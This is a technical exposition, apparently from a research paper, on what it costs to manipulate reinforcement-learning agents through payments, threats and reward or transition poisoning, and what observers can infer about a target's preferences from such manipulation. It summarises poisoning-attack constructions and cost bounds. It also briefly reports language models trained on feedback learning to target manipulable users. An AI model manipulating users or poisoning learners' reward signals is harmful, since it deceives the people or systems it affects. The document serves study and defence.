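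In an invented example with discount factor γ = 0.9, a target in state 0 has two actions. Action A gives reward a and leaves the target in state 0. Action B gives no immediate reward and moves the target permanently to state 1, where it receives b at every step. Always taking A is worth 10a, and taking B is worth 0.9 × 10b = 9b. Consider two targets, both with a = 1, but one with b = 1 and the other with b = 0. For both, A is worth 10, while B is worth 9 to the first and 0 to the second, so both choose A without interference. To get a target to take B, the manipulator has to offer a one-off payment of 10a − 9b, which is 1 for the first target and 10 for the second. The second target therefore requires ten times the payment, even though both have the same natural policy.

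The margin ε is needed because a target that is exactly indifferent may not do what the manipulator wants. The margin can be expensive because the target could take A once more and collect the payment for B a step later, losing only a tenth of B's value. To make B better than this delay by 0.1, the manipulator has to add 1 to the payment, which raises the two costs from 1 and 10 to 2 and 11. We ignore the margin below unless it matters.

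### Payments and the preference gap

The preference gap is how much the target loses, by its own reward function, if it follows the induced policy instead of its natural one. From a starting state s₀, the gap is V(s₀) − V_π(s₀), where V is the highest value the target can get and V_π is the value of the induced policy. In the two-state example, the gap and the payment are both 10a − 9b. The two are always equal if the manipulator can pay for particular actions, does not punish, and discounts at the same rate as the target.

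The payments must at least equal the gap, because the target can ignore them and follow its natural policy, which is worth V(s₀). Payments equal to the gap are enough if, whenever the target takes the action π prescribes in state s, the manipulator pays the value the target loses by taking it, V(s) − Q(s, π(s)). Following π is then worth V(s) from every state s, and no other action is worth more.

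For the three employees from the previous section, suppose the manager wants the office to be full every day and everyone starts rested.

| Employee | Value of natural policy | Value of office every day | Preference gap | Least bonus per office day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Beth | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Carol | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A bonus of 1 therefore brings in Ann but not Beth. Beth's gap is 2.5 times Ann's because, apart from potential shaping, her rewards are Ann's multiplied by 2.5, so the difference in cost comes only from scale. Scale doesn't affect what an optimal target does without a payment, but it does affect how large a payment is needed to change the target's behavior. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a car buyer offered a five-dollar discount. The seller may know exactly which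 features the buyer prefers and still offer far too little.

Potential shaping alone does not affect the preference gap, because it changes V(s₀) and V_π(s₀) by the same amount. The manager's cost is therefore the same for the person who dislikes the office by a flat 0.8 a day and for Ann, who likes the office but hates being tired.

Zhang and Parkes compute the least payment with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In their model, rewards and payments depend on the state the target is in, and d(s) is the payment for being in state s. Write V_d(s) for the discounted sum of payments and V_{R+d}(s) for the discounted sum of rewards and payments, if the target starts in s and follows π. The program is:

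minimise V_d(s₀), subject to

- Σ [p(s′|s, π(s)) − p(s′|s, a)] V_{R+d}(s′) ≥ ε, summed over s′, for every state s and every action a other than π(s);
- d(s) ≥ 0 for every state s;
- V_d(s₀) ≤ D_max.

The first constraint makes π strictly optimal. The present reward is the same whatever the target does, so the prescribed action only has to lead to better states than the alternatives. The second constraint rules out punishments, and the third limits total spending to D_max. The constraints are linear in the payments because the policy is fixed in advance, so each value is a weighted sum of rewards and payments.

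Payments tied to states give less control than payments tied to actions. Zhang and Parkes describe a target with two states that can stay where it is or move. No state payments can make it strictly prefer to stay in both, since each state would have to be better than the other. State payments can also cost more than the preference gap. Suppose the firm can reward Ann only for turning up tired. It has to pay about 0.89 for each tired morning to bring her in every day. If she starts out tired, this comes to 8.9 in total. Her gap is still 8, but the firm also pays for the first morning, when she would have been tired anyway.

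The program requires the manipulator to know R, the target's reward. Zhang and Parkes use the program as one step in a method for learning an unknown reward from a target's responses to incentives. They assume that the target adds the payments to its own rewards, plans perfectly and ignores how its behaviour will affect later offers.

### Tampering with the reward signal

A manipulator who can alter what a learning agent is told about its rewards does not have to pay it anything. Researchers call this reward poisoning. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, studied an agent that learns from a fixed set of records, each listing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent estimates the transition probabilities and the average reward of each action in each state, and then computes the best policy. The attacker may change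 the recorded rewards but nothing else. He looks for the smallest change that satisfies

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than π(s),

where the agent calculates Q from the tampered rewards.

This problem always has a solution. Ma and colleagues prove this by constructing one, in which the attacker replaces the reward of every wanted action with (1 − γ)ε and the reward of every other action with −γε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. An agent that follows π gets 0.1 at every step, for a total discounted reward of 1. An agent that departs from π once and then returns to it gets −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0, so following π is better by the required margin of 1 in every state.

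The original rewards do not appear in this solution and affect only how much the attacker has to change. If he does not care about the size of his changes, he can show every agent the same table and get the same policy from all of them, whatever their original rewards were. This gives him the constant map of Ward's theorem.

Ma and colleagues bound the size of the change from both sides. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the best unwanted action beats the wanted one under the original rewards, plus the margin. If T is the number of records and n is the smallest number of records for any action in any state, the least cost satisfies

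½(1 − γ) Δ n^(1/k) ≤ cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) Δ T^(1/k).

The number k sets how the attacker measures the size of his changes. With k = 1 he adds them up, with k = 2 he takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and as k goes to infinity only the largest change counts. Both bounds are proportional to Δ, so an attacker can estimate his cost from the original data before he solves the problem.

Δ is the loss from the single worst departure from the natural policy, while the preference gap is the discounted sum of the losses from all departures. Ann loses 0.8 each time she goes to the office, so Δ is 0.8 and the gap is 8. In the two-state example, the target departs only once, and both quantities are 10a − 9b.

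With γ = 0.9, the upper bound is at least 19 times the lower bound. In a demonstration with two states, Ma and colleagues started with an agent that got a reward of 1 for staying put and 0 for moving. They wanted it to prefer moving at every step by a margin of 1. The lowest-cost attack swapped the two rewards in both states. This changed four rewards by 1 each, for a cost of 2 with k = 2, between the bounds of 0.1 and 3.8.

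Our two-state example attains the lower bound. Suppose the attacker cares only about the largest single change. For the target with a = 1 and b = 1, he lowers the reward of A by 0.05 and raises the other two rewards by 0.05. A forever is then worth 9.5, and so is B. For the target with b = 0, he needs changes of 0.5. Both amounts are much smaller than the payments of 1 and 10 because he repeats a small change at every step and alters both sides of the comparison, but the second is still ten times the first.

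Attacks can be very small relative to the original rewards. Ma and colleagues also attacked a simulated vehicle that learned to drive to one point, and made it drive close to another. Over 400 records, the total change to the rewards was 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards on the same measure. This learner can only acquire policies in which its control signal is a linear function of its position and speed, so an attacker cannot make it follow an arbitrary policy. The guarantee that a solution exists holds for learners that can represent every policy.

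### How often a state comes up

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, derived similar bounds for targets that maximise average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. To check that π is the best policy, the attacker only has to compare it with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With ten states and two actions, this means 10 comparisons instead of the 1,023 needed to compare π with every other policy.

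For each such deviation, which takes action a instead of π(s) in state s, they define

χ(s, a) = (average reward of the deviation − average reward of π + ε) / μ(s),

and set χ to zero if this is negative. Here μ(s) is the share of time that a target following the deviation spends in state s. The attacker can always succeed by lowering the reward of each unwanted action by χ(s, a), so these amounts give an upper bound on his cost.

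Because the gain from a deviation is divided by μ(s), even a small gain can require a large reward change in a rarely visited state. Suppose that a deviation would raise the target's average reward by only 0.01, but that the target would be in the relevant state only 1 per cent of the time. The attacker has to lower the reward there by 0.01/0.01 = 1, which is as large a change as for a deviation worth 1 at every step.

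The lower bound is half the largest χ(s, a), multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how little the next state depends on the target's current state and action. The number is 1 if the next state has the same distribution for every state and action, and 0 if two actions can lead to entirely different states. For the employee, home leads to a rested morning and office to a tired one, so the number and the lower bound are both 0, which only rules out a negative cost. The upper bound is therefore the useful one in many ordinary environments.

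### Changing what actions lead to

A manipulator can change the transition probabilities instead of the rewards. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) lets an attacker change both and choose how heavily to weight each kind of change. The attacker makes an unwanted action worse by moving probability from the good states it leads to onto the worst one, as long as this takes less weighted change than lowering the action's reward directly. Moving a small probability x from one state to another changes the value of the action by x times the discounted difference between the values of the two states. A small change in the transitions therefore has a large effect when the target cares a lot about which state it ends up in, and no effect when it does not care at all.

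Which targets are cheap to influence depends on what the manipulator can change. Suppose the firm runs a comfortable shuttle bus, so that office days no longer leave anyone tired. Ann now comes in without a bonus, as she did when her firm moved to her street. If the bus costs less than 8, it is cheaper than the bonus. But Beth doesn't mind being tired, so no bus will change her behaviour. More generally, Rakhsha and colleagues note that an attack that changes only transitions may be impossible, whereas one that changes only rewards is always possible in their setting.

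### When the manipulator can change only some rewards

An attacker may be able to falsify rewards only in certain states. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, asked when such an attacker can still induce a policy. Their agent learns by trial and error to minimise costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

In states where the attacker can't falsify costs, he has to make the unwanted actions look bad by changing the reported costs in the states they lead to. Raising the reported costs in one state makes every action that leads there look worse. Huang and Zhu collect these effects in a matrix H. Each row stands for an unwanted action in a state where the attacker can't falsify costs, and each column for a state where he can. The agent avoids the row's action only if its cost exceeds a threshold, and the entry gives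 the effect on that threshold of raising the cost of the wanted action in the column's state. If some combination of changes x makes every entry of Hx negative, the attacker can induce the policy whatever the true costs are, by multiplying x by a number large enough to outweigh them. H depends on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the policy he wants, but not on the true costs.

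In Huang and Zhu's example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 can open or shut the valve of a reservoir with three water levels. The attacker wants the valve shut when the reservoir is full, which risks an overflow, and open at the other two levels. He can falsify costs at the full and middle levels but not at the lowest. At the lowest level, an open valve keeps the water there, while a shut valve lets it rise to the middle level half the time and to the full level a tenth of the time. If the attacker reports high enough costs at the higher levels, the agent will keep the valve open at the lowest level to avoid them. Here H has a single row, (−0.59, −0.48), so any increase in the two costs helps the attacker. Huang and Zhu point out that he could also succeed by falsifying costs at the full level alone.

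An attacker who can falsify the signal in every state can induce any policy. Whether a policy can be induced therefore doesn't depend on the target's reward, and the same is true of partial access that meets the condition on H. If there is no limit on the size of the falsification, the attacker can bring every target to the same policy.

The size of the falsification an attacker needs depends on the true costs. Huang and Zhu define a robust region around the true costs, within which no falsification can induce the policy the attacker wants. In the reservoir example, suppose the attacker wants to change only the agent's behaviour at the full level, from opening the valve to shutting it. Opening is better by 35.3, so he will fail unless he changes some reported cost by at least (1 − 0.8) × 35.3/2, or about 3.5. The true costs range from −10 to 30. The lower bound of Ma and colleagues gives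 the same threshold if only the largest single change counts and the margin is zero. A change of this size is necessary but may not be enough.

Limits on the rewards also restrict the attacker. In the two-state example, suppose that no reward can go below 0 and that the attacker can only lower the reward of A. He can move the target with b = 1 by lowering that reward below 0.9. But even lowering it to 0 only makes the target with b = 0 indifferent, so he can't make that target strictly prefer B. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when rewards are bounded, attacks on rewards alone fail for some environments and policies. An attacker who can also override some of the agent's actions can succeed against any learning algorithm that is efficient in a certain sense. In such an attack, both the total change in rewards and the number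 of overridden actions grow roughly with the square root of the learning time.

### Choosing which policy to induce

So far we have assumed that the manipulator wants one particular policy. Often he would accept any of several, and then he has to work out which gives him the most value for what it costs to induce. This is much harder than finding the cost of a single policy.

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider a manipulator with a fixed budget who wants to induce the policy he values most. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method solves it in general unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In the policy version, a target passes a row of items and can take or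 leave each one. Carrying an item lowers the target's reward by the item's weight, and the manipulator gains the item's value. He has to compensate the target for the weight it carries, so his budget works like the weight limit. The compensation for any given set is just the sum of its weights, but there are 2ⁿ possible sets of n items.

Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, found a similar difficulty when the designer wants to keep the target away from certain actions but will accept any policy that avoids them. The designer has to change the rewards so that every policy within ε of the best is permitted. This can cost less than forcing one particular policy, but there can be exponentially many permitted policies, and the designer has to find one that can be induced at low cost. He can't choose separately in each state, because an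 action in one state affects which states the target visits later, and therefore the cost of influencing the target there.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, it is NP-hard even to find a solution whose cost is guaranteed to be within a factor of √((|S| · |A|)^(1−p)) of the minimum, for any constant p between 0 and 1. This difficulty disappears if the target's actions have no effect on the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately. In each state, the lowest-cost permitted action to induce is the one with the highest immediate reward.

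They also relate the cost to the preference gap. Suppose the designer minimises the size of his changes plus λ times the loss in the target's performance under its original rewards. Let G be the preference gap of the best permitted policy, multiplied by 1 − γ to turn it into a loss per step, and let μ be the smallest share of time that any policy spends in a state it visits at all. The minimum then lies between

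(λ + (1 − γ)/2) G and (λ + 1/μ) G + (ε/μ) √(|S| · |A|).

If even the best permitted policy is much worse for the target than its natural one, the designer can't avoid a high total. But within these bounds, a policy with a larger gap can cost less to induce. In one simulation, an agent could reach goals worth 50, 10 and 5, and the designer had to keep it from heading for the 50. The agent's best permitted policy was to go for the 10. A search over policies found that steering it to the 5 cost less, which reduced the total from 14.96 to 3.82. This could not happen with payments for particular actions, because the cost of each policy would equal its preference gap.

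### Threats

A threat can induce the same policy as a payment at no cost to the manipulator, as long as the target gives in. If the manager threatens to fine Ann slightly more than 0.8 for each home day, she comes in every day and he never collects the fine. The preference gap is still 8, but Ann now bears it, whereas the manager bears it when he pays the smallest sufficient bonus.

In the work on poisoning, the attack most like a threat changes the rewards of unwanted actions only. Rakhsha and colleagues apply it to agents that learn as they go. The attacker has to act only when the agent deviates, so his average cost per step falls towards zero as the agent learns to avoid those actions. If he also changed the rewards of wanted actions, he would have to keep doing so for as long as the agent complied.

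The size of the threat needed still varies between targets. In the two-state example, a fine on each use of A must exceed a − 0.9b, which is 0.1 for the target with b = 1 and 1 for the target with b = 0. But a manipulator who can credibly threaten a fine of more than 1 can use it on both, at no more cost than a smaller one. In the office example, a fine of just over 2 brings in Ann, Beth and Carol at no cost to the manager. A bonus of 2 for everyone would cost him 60 in total, while bonuses tailored to each employee would cost 28. A manager who pays bonuses therefore has much more reason to find out how his employees differ, and to treat them differently, than a manager who threatens fines.

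If a threat fails, the manager may have to either carry it out, which hurts him too, or lose credibility. The largest penalty he can plausibly impose also limits whom he can influence. If that penalty is 1, he can move Ann but not Beth. Promises depend on credibility too. Zhang and Parkes contrast their budget-limited payments with earlier work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on k-implementation, in which an outside party influences the players of a game by assigning rewards to outcomes. That party has unlimited rewards to give and relies on the players knowing this.

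### Differences between real targets

The models above assume that the manipulator knows what the target wants and that the target responds optimally. People are less predictable, but a manipulator can learn to steer them. Dezfouli et al. (2020) trained neural networks to model human choices and used them to build artificial adversaries. The adversaries succeeded in all three tasks tested, which involved choosing between options, holding back a response and dealing with another player for money. These results show that people can be steered in simple laboratory tasks, but not how much more it takes to steer one person than another. The adversaries also exploit how people learn and choose, which can vary between people who want the same things.

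Work on language models has looked more directly at differences between targets. In 2024, Williams and colleagues reported that models trained to get good feedback from simulated users could learn to single out the users who were susceptible to manipulation. The manipulation map thus varied with the target's susceptibility. An observer can infer the target's preferences from that variation only to the extent that susceptibility and preferences are related, as with the employees' addresses in the previous section.

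In the two-state example with a general discount factor γ, the payment needed to induce B is (a − γb)/(1 − γ). For the target with a = 1 and b = 1, this is 1 whatever γ is, because the target loses only one step's reward by taking B. For the target with a = 1 and b = 0, it is 100 if γ = 0.99, 10 if γ = 0.9 and only 2 if γ = 0.5. An impatient target that gets nothing from state 1 can therefore require almost as small a payment as a patient one that likes both states equally.

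## Inferring the reward from the policy a cost-conscious manipulator chose

A manipulator who bears a cost for manipulation will change the policies of targets that are easy to manipulate and leave the others alone, so an observer who sees which policies changed learns something about what the targets want. Ward mentions this possibility in one sentence of his corollary, and we can work it out with some algebra. We assume at first that the manipulator knows the target's reward function. All the numerical examples are illustrations.

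### One inequality for each alternative

Write w(π) for what the policy π is worth to the manipulator, which we call its benefit, and c(R, π) for its inducement cost, as before. The manipulator picks the policy with the largest w(π) − c(R, π). If he picked π when he could have induced π′ instead, then

w(π) − c(R, π) ≥ w(π′) − c(R, π′),

and therefore

c(R, π) − c(R, π′) ≤ w(π) − w(π′).

For this target, the extra cost of inducing the chosen policy instead of the alternative is therefore at most its extra value to the manipulator. The observer gets one such inequality for every policy the manipulator passed over, including the target's natural policy, which costs nothing to induce.

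Economists often infer preferences from inequalities of this kind. *Moment Inequalities and Their Application* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2015) gives conditions under which the inequalities implied by someone's optimal choice can be used for estimation. The unknown preferences usually belong to the person who chose, but here the observer uses the manipulator's choice to learn about the target's reward.

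The inequalities become simpler if the manipulator pays for particular actions, so that the inducement cost equals the preference gap, V(s₀) − V_π(s₀). The value of the natural policy, V(s₀), is the same whatever the manipulator induces, so it cancels:

V_π(s₀) + w(π) ≥ V_π′(s₀) + w(π′).

The manipulator induces the policy with the greatest combined value to himself and the target. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) use the one-step version of this rule in *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*. The smallest payment that gets an agent to take action j is the agent's reward for its favourite action minus its reward for j, and the payer wants the action whose benefit to him minus that payment is largest.

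Suppose the manager values each office day at 1. Starting from a rested morning and with γ = 0.9, an employee is worth 10 to him if she comes in every day, 5.3 if she alternates, and nothing if she stays at home. A recruiter who sees an employee in the office every day can infer that this policy costs at most 10 more to induce than staying at home, and at most 4.7 more than alternating. Ann satisfies both inequalities, since her costs are 8 for the office, 4.2 for alternating and 0 for home. Getting Beth to come in every day would cost 20, so the manager leaves her at home.

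This is the same behaviour that a bonus of 1 per office day produced earlier. The two match because, when the manipulator's benefit is a discounted sum of daily amounts, the policy with the greatest total value is optimal for the target's rewards plus those amounts. The target behaves as if the manipulator had handed over his whole benefit, although the manager pays Ann only 0.8 a day and keeps 0.2. The observer can therefore use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that make the observed policy optimal, and then subtract the manipulator's daily benefit from them.

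The manipulator's benefit also provides a unit for measuring the target's reward, which natural behaviour does not. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, argues that an observer of optimal choices should estimate a set of utility functions instead of a single one, because any increasing transformation of a utility function leads to the same choices. The observer of a manipulated target still gets a set of possible reward functions, but doubling every reward in one of these functions may now produce a function outside the set. Ann's and Beth's preferences differ only in scale, but the manager's choices distinguish them because his benefit is the same for both.

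The manipulator in Zhang and Parkes's work gets the best policy his budget allows, without weighing benefit against cost. In their experiments, simulated parents want a child to come straight home from school, but their budget is usually only enough to get the child home after a stop at the park. An observer who sees the child stop at the park on the way home can infer that this policy cost no more than the budget and that the direct route would have cost more. The observer learns nothing about the cost of policies the parents like less, since the parents would have ignored those however little they cost.

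### The two-state example

In the two-state example from the previous section, the target can keep taking action A, which is worth 10a, or take action B, which is worth 9b. Let B be worth 5 to the manipulator and A be worth nothing. He gets the target to take B if

10a − 9b ≤ 5.

The target with a = 1 and b = 1 has a gap of 1, so the manipulator acts on it at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 4. The target with a = 1 and b = 0 has a gap of 10, so he leaves it alone. An observer who knows the benefit can then tell the two targets apart, which would be impossible from their natural behaviour because both would have taken A.

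The observer also learns something from the target that nobody paid. Without a manipulator, he could infer from A only that 10a − 9b is at least 0. Because a manipulator with a benefit of 5 was present and did not act, he can infer that 10a − 9b is at least 5. If he knows that a = 1, he can conclude that b is at most 0.56.

### When a stronger manipulator reveals more

Now suppose the observer thinks that every gap between 0 and 20 is equally likely. A manipulator with a benefit of 5 moves the targets with gaps up to 5, which are a quarter of the total. The gap fully determines the action, so the information that the action carries about the gap equals the observer's uncertainty about the action beforehand. If a share q of the targets takes B, this is

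−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

With q = 1/4, the result is 0.81 bits. The second row of the table below gives the results for other benefits. In the third row, 10a − 9b ranges from −20 to 20. A negative value means that the target prefers B and takes it without payment, as half of the targets do.

| Benefit to the manipulator | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits, if 10a − 9b lies between 0 and 20 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |
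| Bits, if 10a − 9b lies between −20 and 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0 |

One binary action can carry at most 1 bit, which it does when half of the targets take each action. If every target prefers A, a weak manipulator brings the split closer to even, so the observer learns more than without manipulation. Once the benefit passes 10, a stronger manipulator makes the split uneven again. If the targets already divide evenly, any manipulation makes the split less even, and the information falls steadily as the manipulator gets stronger. Whether a stronger manipulator hides more therefore depends on how many targets would have done what he wants anyway.

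More information about the gap doesn't always help answer the observer's question. Suppose 10a − 9b lies between −20 and 20, the benefit is 10, and the observer wants to know only which action the target naturally prefers. If he sees A, he can be certain that the target prefers A. If he sees B, the probability that the target prefers B is two thirds, since the other third of the targets that take B do so only because they are paid.

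At a benefit of 20, the manipulator moves every target, so the manipulation map is constant and the observer learns nothing. Ward's theorem describes this limit. If the possible gaps have an upper bound, any benefit above that bound reduces the information to zero. Otherwise, the information only approaches zero as the benefit grows.

The limit also requires that the manipulator value one policy far above all the others. Suppose a manager would pay anything to keep the employee from working at home but doesn't care whether she goes to the office or to a café. He picks whichever is cheaper to induce, so the recruiter learns from his choice which of the two she would rather do, no matter how rich the manager is.

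### A payment fixed in advance

A manipulator who doesn't know the target's reward can't match his payment to the gap. The simplest thing he can do is post one payment for B and let each target decide. If the gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, a payment of x attracts a share x/20 of the targets, and with a benefit of 5 his expected profit is

(x/20)(5 − x).

The manipulator's expected profit is largest when x = 2.5. A higher payment would attract more targets but leave him less profit on each. An observer who knows all this but can't see the payment infers that the gap is at most 2.5 if the target takes B, and at least 2.5 if it takes A. One target in eight takes B, so the observer gets 0.54 bits on average, compared with 0.81 bits if the manipulator had known the reward.

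For large benefits, by contrast, the observer learns more when the manipulator doesn't know the targets' rewards. With a benefit of 20, the ignorant manipulator offers 10 and half of the targets accept, so the observer gets a full bit. A manipulator who knew the rewards would have moved every target and revealed nothing. The ignorant manipulator offers 20, which moves every target, only when the benefit reaches 40.

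The manipulator's ignorance matters even more if many targets already prefer B, because he has to pay them too. Let 10a − 9b lie between −20 and 20 again. A posted payment of x brings in an extra x/40 of the targets. The manipulator gains his benefit minus x on each of them, but he also pays x to each of the half who would have taken B without payment. If his benefit is 20 or less, no payment is worth posting, so he leaves everyone alone and the observer sees the natural policies.

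A manipulator who deals with the same target repeatedly can adjust the offer. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) gives the example of a landlord who pays the heating bill and offers the tenant money to choose a different thermostat setting. The landlord doesn't know how much the tenant would need, so she starts with probabilities for the possible amounts and uses each answer to rule some of them out. She plans her offers to keep her total cost down over all the rounds, balancing what an offer costs today against what she will learn from the answer.

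This changes what the observer should infer from a single action. For example, suppose the gap can be anywhere from 0 to 20, the manipulator gains 5 per round, and the target considers only the present offer. Over two rounds, the manipulator's best plan is to offer 2.14 first, then repeat it if the target accepts or raise it to 3.57 if the target refuses. If the observer sees only the second round and the target chooses B, he can infer that the gap is at most 3.57. If he assumed that the manipulator was making a single offer, he would put the limit at 2.5.

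### Payments the observer can see

If the observer sees the payment, he no longer has to work out what the manipulator would have offered. As long as the target responds optimally, its answer bounds the gap directly, as with the employee's bonus. This holds whatever B is worth to the manipulator and whatever the manipulator believes about the target.

With more than two actions, the observer again gets an inequality for each action the target did not take. Dogan and colleagues write these as

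r_i + x_i ≥ r_j + x_j for every action j,

where i is the action the agent chose, r stands for the agent's rewards and x for the payments on offer. Suppose an employer offers 1 for a day in the office, 0.5 for a day in a café and nothing for a day at home, and that the choice affects only that day. An employee who picks the café shows that she values it at least 0.5 more than the office, and at most 0.5 less than home. As Dogan and colleagues point out, the observer can still learn only differences between rewards. When actions have later consequences, Zhang and Parkes apply the same idea to whole policies, by requiring that the observed policy be optimal for the reward plus the visible payments.

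*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) considers agents whose reward for an action is a weighted sum of the action's features. Each inequality restricts the weights, so the observer may also learn about actions that nobody has offered the agent. For example, if the features of a workplace are noise and distance, an observer who sees an employee choose between the office and the café can learn something about how much the employee would like a library.

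A visible payment is most informative if the manipulator knew the target's reward when he set it. In the two-state example, he then pays each target exactly its gap, so the observer can read the gap off the payment. If the gaps range from 0 to 20 and the manipulator's benefit exceeds 20, every target takes B, and the observer can learn a target's gap only from the payment. This is consistent with Ward's theorem, which concerns an observer who sees only the policy. If the target can bargain for a share of the manipulator's profit, however, the payment will exceed the gap and give the observer only an upper bound on it.

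People respond to payments less predictably than an optimal target does. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) study a regulator who pays people to make greener choices, such as cycling instead of driving. Each person chooses with Boltzmann-style randomness, so a higher payment makes the green choice more likely but not certain. The regulator wants to reduce environmental harm without spending too much on people who would have cycled anyway. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues prove that the best payment never rises with a person's own liking for the green choice, and that it is always less than the monetary value of the harm avoided.

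An observer who knows the regulator's problem can work backwards from such a payment. Let D be the value of the harm avoided, θ the amount of randomness in the person's choices, and q the probability that she makes the green choice when the regulator offers her x. If the best payment is positive, it satisfies

D − x = θ/(1 − q).

With D = 5 and θ = 1, a payment of 3 implies that q = 1/2, so the payment exactly offsets her dislike of the green choice and her gap is 3. A payment of 3.5 implies q = 1/3 and a gap of about 4.2. A payment of 1 implies q = 3/4, so she is almost indifferent without the payment. Equating the payment with the gap would be wrong in the last two cases.

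The regulator in the paper has to infer people's preferences from their past choices. Using travel data from London, Araldo and colleagues simulated three types of traveller, who leaned towards cycling, public transport and driving. The best payments for a bicycle trip were nothing, 0.1 pounds and 0.9 pounds respectively. An observer who sees an offer of 0.9 pounds can tell that the regulator has classified the traveller as a driver. The classification may be wrong, particularly early on, when the regulator has seen few trips.

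### What the observer has to know

An observer who sees only the policy needs to know the manipulator's benefit. Suppose the benefit is 5 and the gap can again be anything from 0 to 20. The table shows what happens if the observer gets the benefit wrong.

| Benefit the observer assumes | Conclusion from B | Conclusion from A | How often he is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gap at most 2 | Gap at least 2 | 60 per cent of the targets that take B |
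| 5 | Gap at most 5 | Gap at least 5 | Never |
| 10 | Gap at most 10 | Gap at least 10 | A third of the targets that take A |

An observer who underestimates the benefit will think the targets that moved were easier to move than they were, and one who overestimates it will think those that stayed put were harder to move. For example, the target with a = 1 and b = 1/3 has a gap of 7 and takes A. An observer who assumes a benefit of 10 and knows that a = 1 will wrongly conclude that b is 0 or less, meaning that the target gets nothing out of state 1 or dislikes it. The observer can guard against these errors by using a range for the benefit. If he is sure only that it is between 4 and 6, he can still infer that the gap is at most 6 if the target takes B and at least 4 if it takes A.

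The observer also needs the manipulator's cost function, which depends on how the manipulator works. In the previous section, an attacker who altered the reward signal and cared only about his largest single change needed changes of 0.05 and 0.5 for targets with gaps of 1 and 10. If he counts these changes as his cost, in the same units as his benefit, a benefit of 5 is enough to justify manipulating both targets. An observer who mistakes him for a manipulator who pays the targets will conclude that both gaps are at most 5. A manipulator who uses credible threats can also manipulate both targets, at no cost to himself.

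Finally, the observer needs to know what the manipulator knew. Suppose the manipulator's estimate of the gap is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, but he trusts it completely. He offers the estimated gap whenever it is positive and no more than 5. If the estimate is too low, the target refuses the offer or gets none, and takes A. If it is too high, the target accepts any offer, but the manipulator makes one only when the true gap is 3 or less. So if the observer sees the target take B, he can infer that the gap is at most 3, but if he sees it take A, he can't rule out any gap and the odds that it is more than 3 only double.

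A more careful manipulator would allow for errors in his estimate of the gap. In Dogan and colleagues' method, the payer sometimes makes random offers to learn, and otherwise offers the estimated gap plus a safety margin that shrinks as he learns more. An observer who mistook one of these padded offers for the exact gap would think the target harder to move than it is. A random offer gives the observer no information about the gap until the target responds.

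Economists face a similar problem when they study how firms decide whether to export, since each firm acts on forecasts that outsiders can't fully see. The method in *What Do Exporters Know?* (Dickstein and Morales, 2018) requires the researcher to observe only part of the information behind these forecasts, but it gives only a range of possible values for the quantities of interest. According to *A primer and user's guide to the discrete choice inequality model*, the method allows for any distribution of expectations as long as firms predict correctly on average. An observer could make the same assumption about a manipulator's estimates of the gap, but it would fail if, for example, the manager consistently underestimated how much his staff dislike commuting.

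## Recovering the reward from a tampered reward signal

An attacker who tampers with a reward signal often wants to change it as little as possible, and an observer who sees the tampered signal can use this to infer what the original may have been. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) works out this inference for a learning agent defending itself. The agent is both target and observer, because it is trying to infer its own rewards. It sees the tampered reward of every action in every state, and it knows the transition probabilities and the rule the attacker uses.

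Suppose the app that scores an employee's days for well-being has a true score of 8 for a home day and 2 for an office day, and neither affects the next day. Her firm secretly changes the scores as little as it can to put the office ahead by 1, so the app shows 4.5 for home and 5.5 for the office. If she believes these scores, she goes to the office every day and gets 2 a day instead of 8.

### The attack as a projection

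Banihashem and colleagues measure a policy by its score, which is its value per step, or V multiplied by 1 − γ. Write R for the true reward function, R̂ for the tampered one and π for the policy the attacker wants to induce. The attacker knows R and chooses the R̂ that minimises

Σ (R̂(s, a) − R(s, a))², summed over all states and actions,

subject to π scoring at least ε more under R̂ than any other deterministic policy. The number ε is the margin. As before, he only has to compare π with the policies that differ from it in a single state.

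These constraints are linear in the rewards. Let ψ_π(s, a) be the share of time that an agent following π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The score of π is then the sum of ψ_π(s, a) R̂(s, a) over all states and actions, written ψ_π · R̂. For the deviation that takes action a instead of π(s) in state s, let u(s, a) be the deviation's list of time shares minus that of π. The constraint is

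u(s, a) · R̂ ≤ −ε.

Each constraint allows only the reward functions on one side of a flat boundary. The attacker replaces the true reward function with the nearest one that satisfies every constraint. This step is called a projection, and it has exactly one solution.

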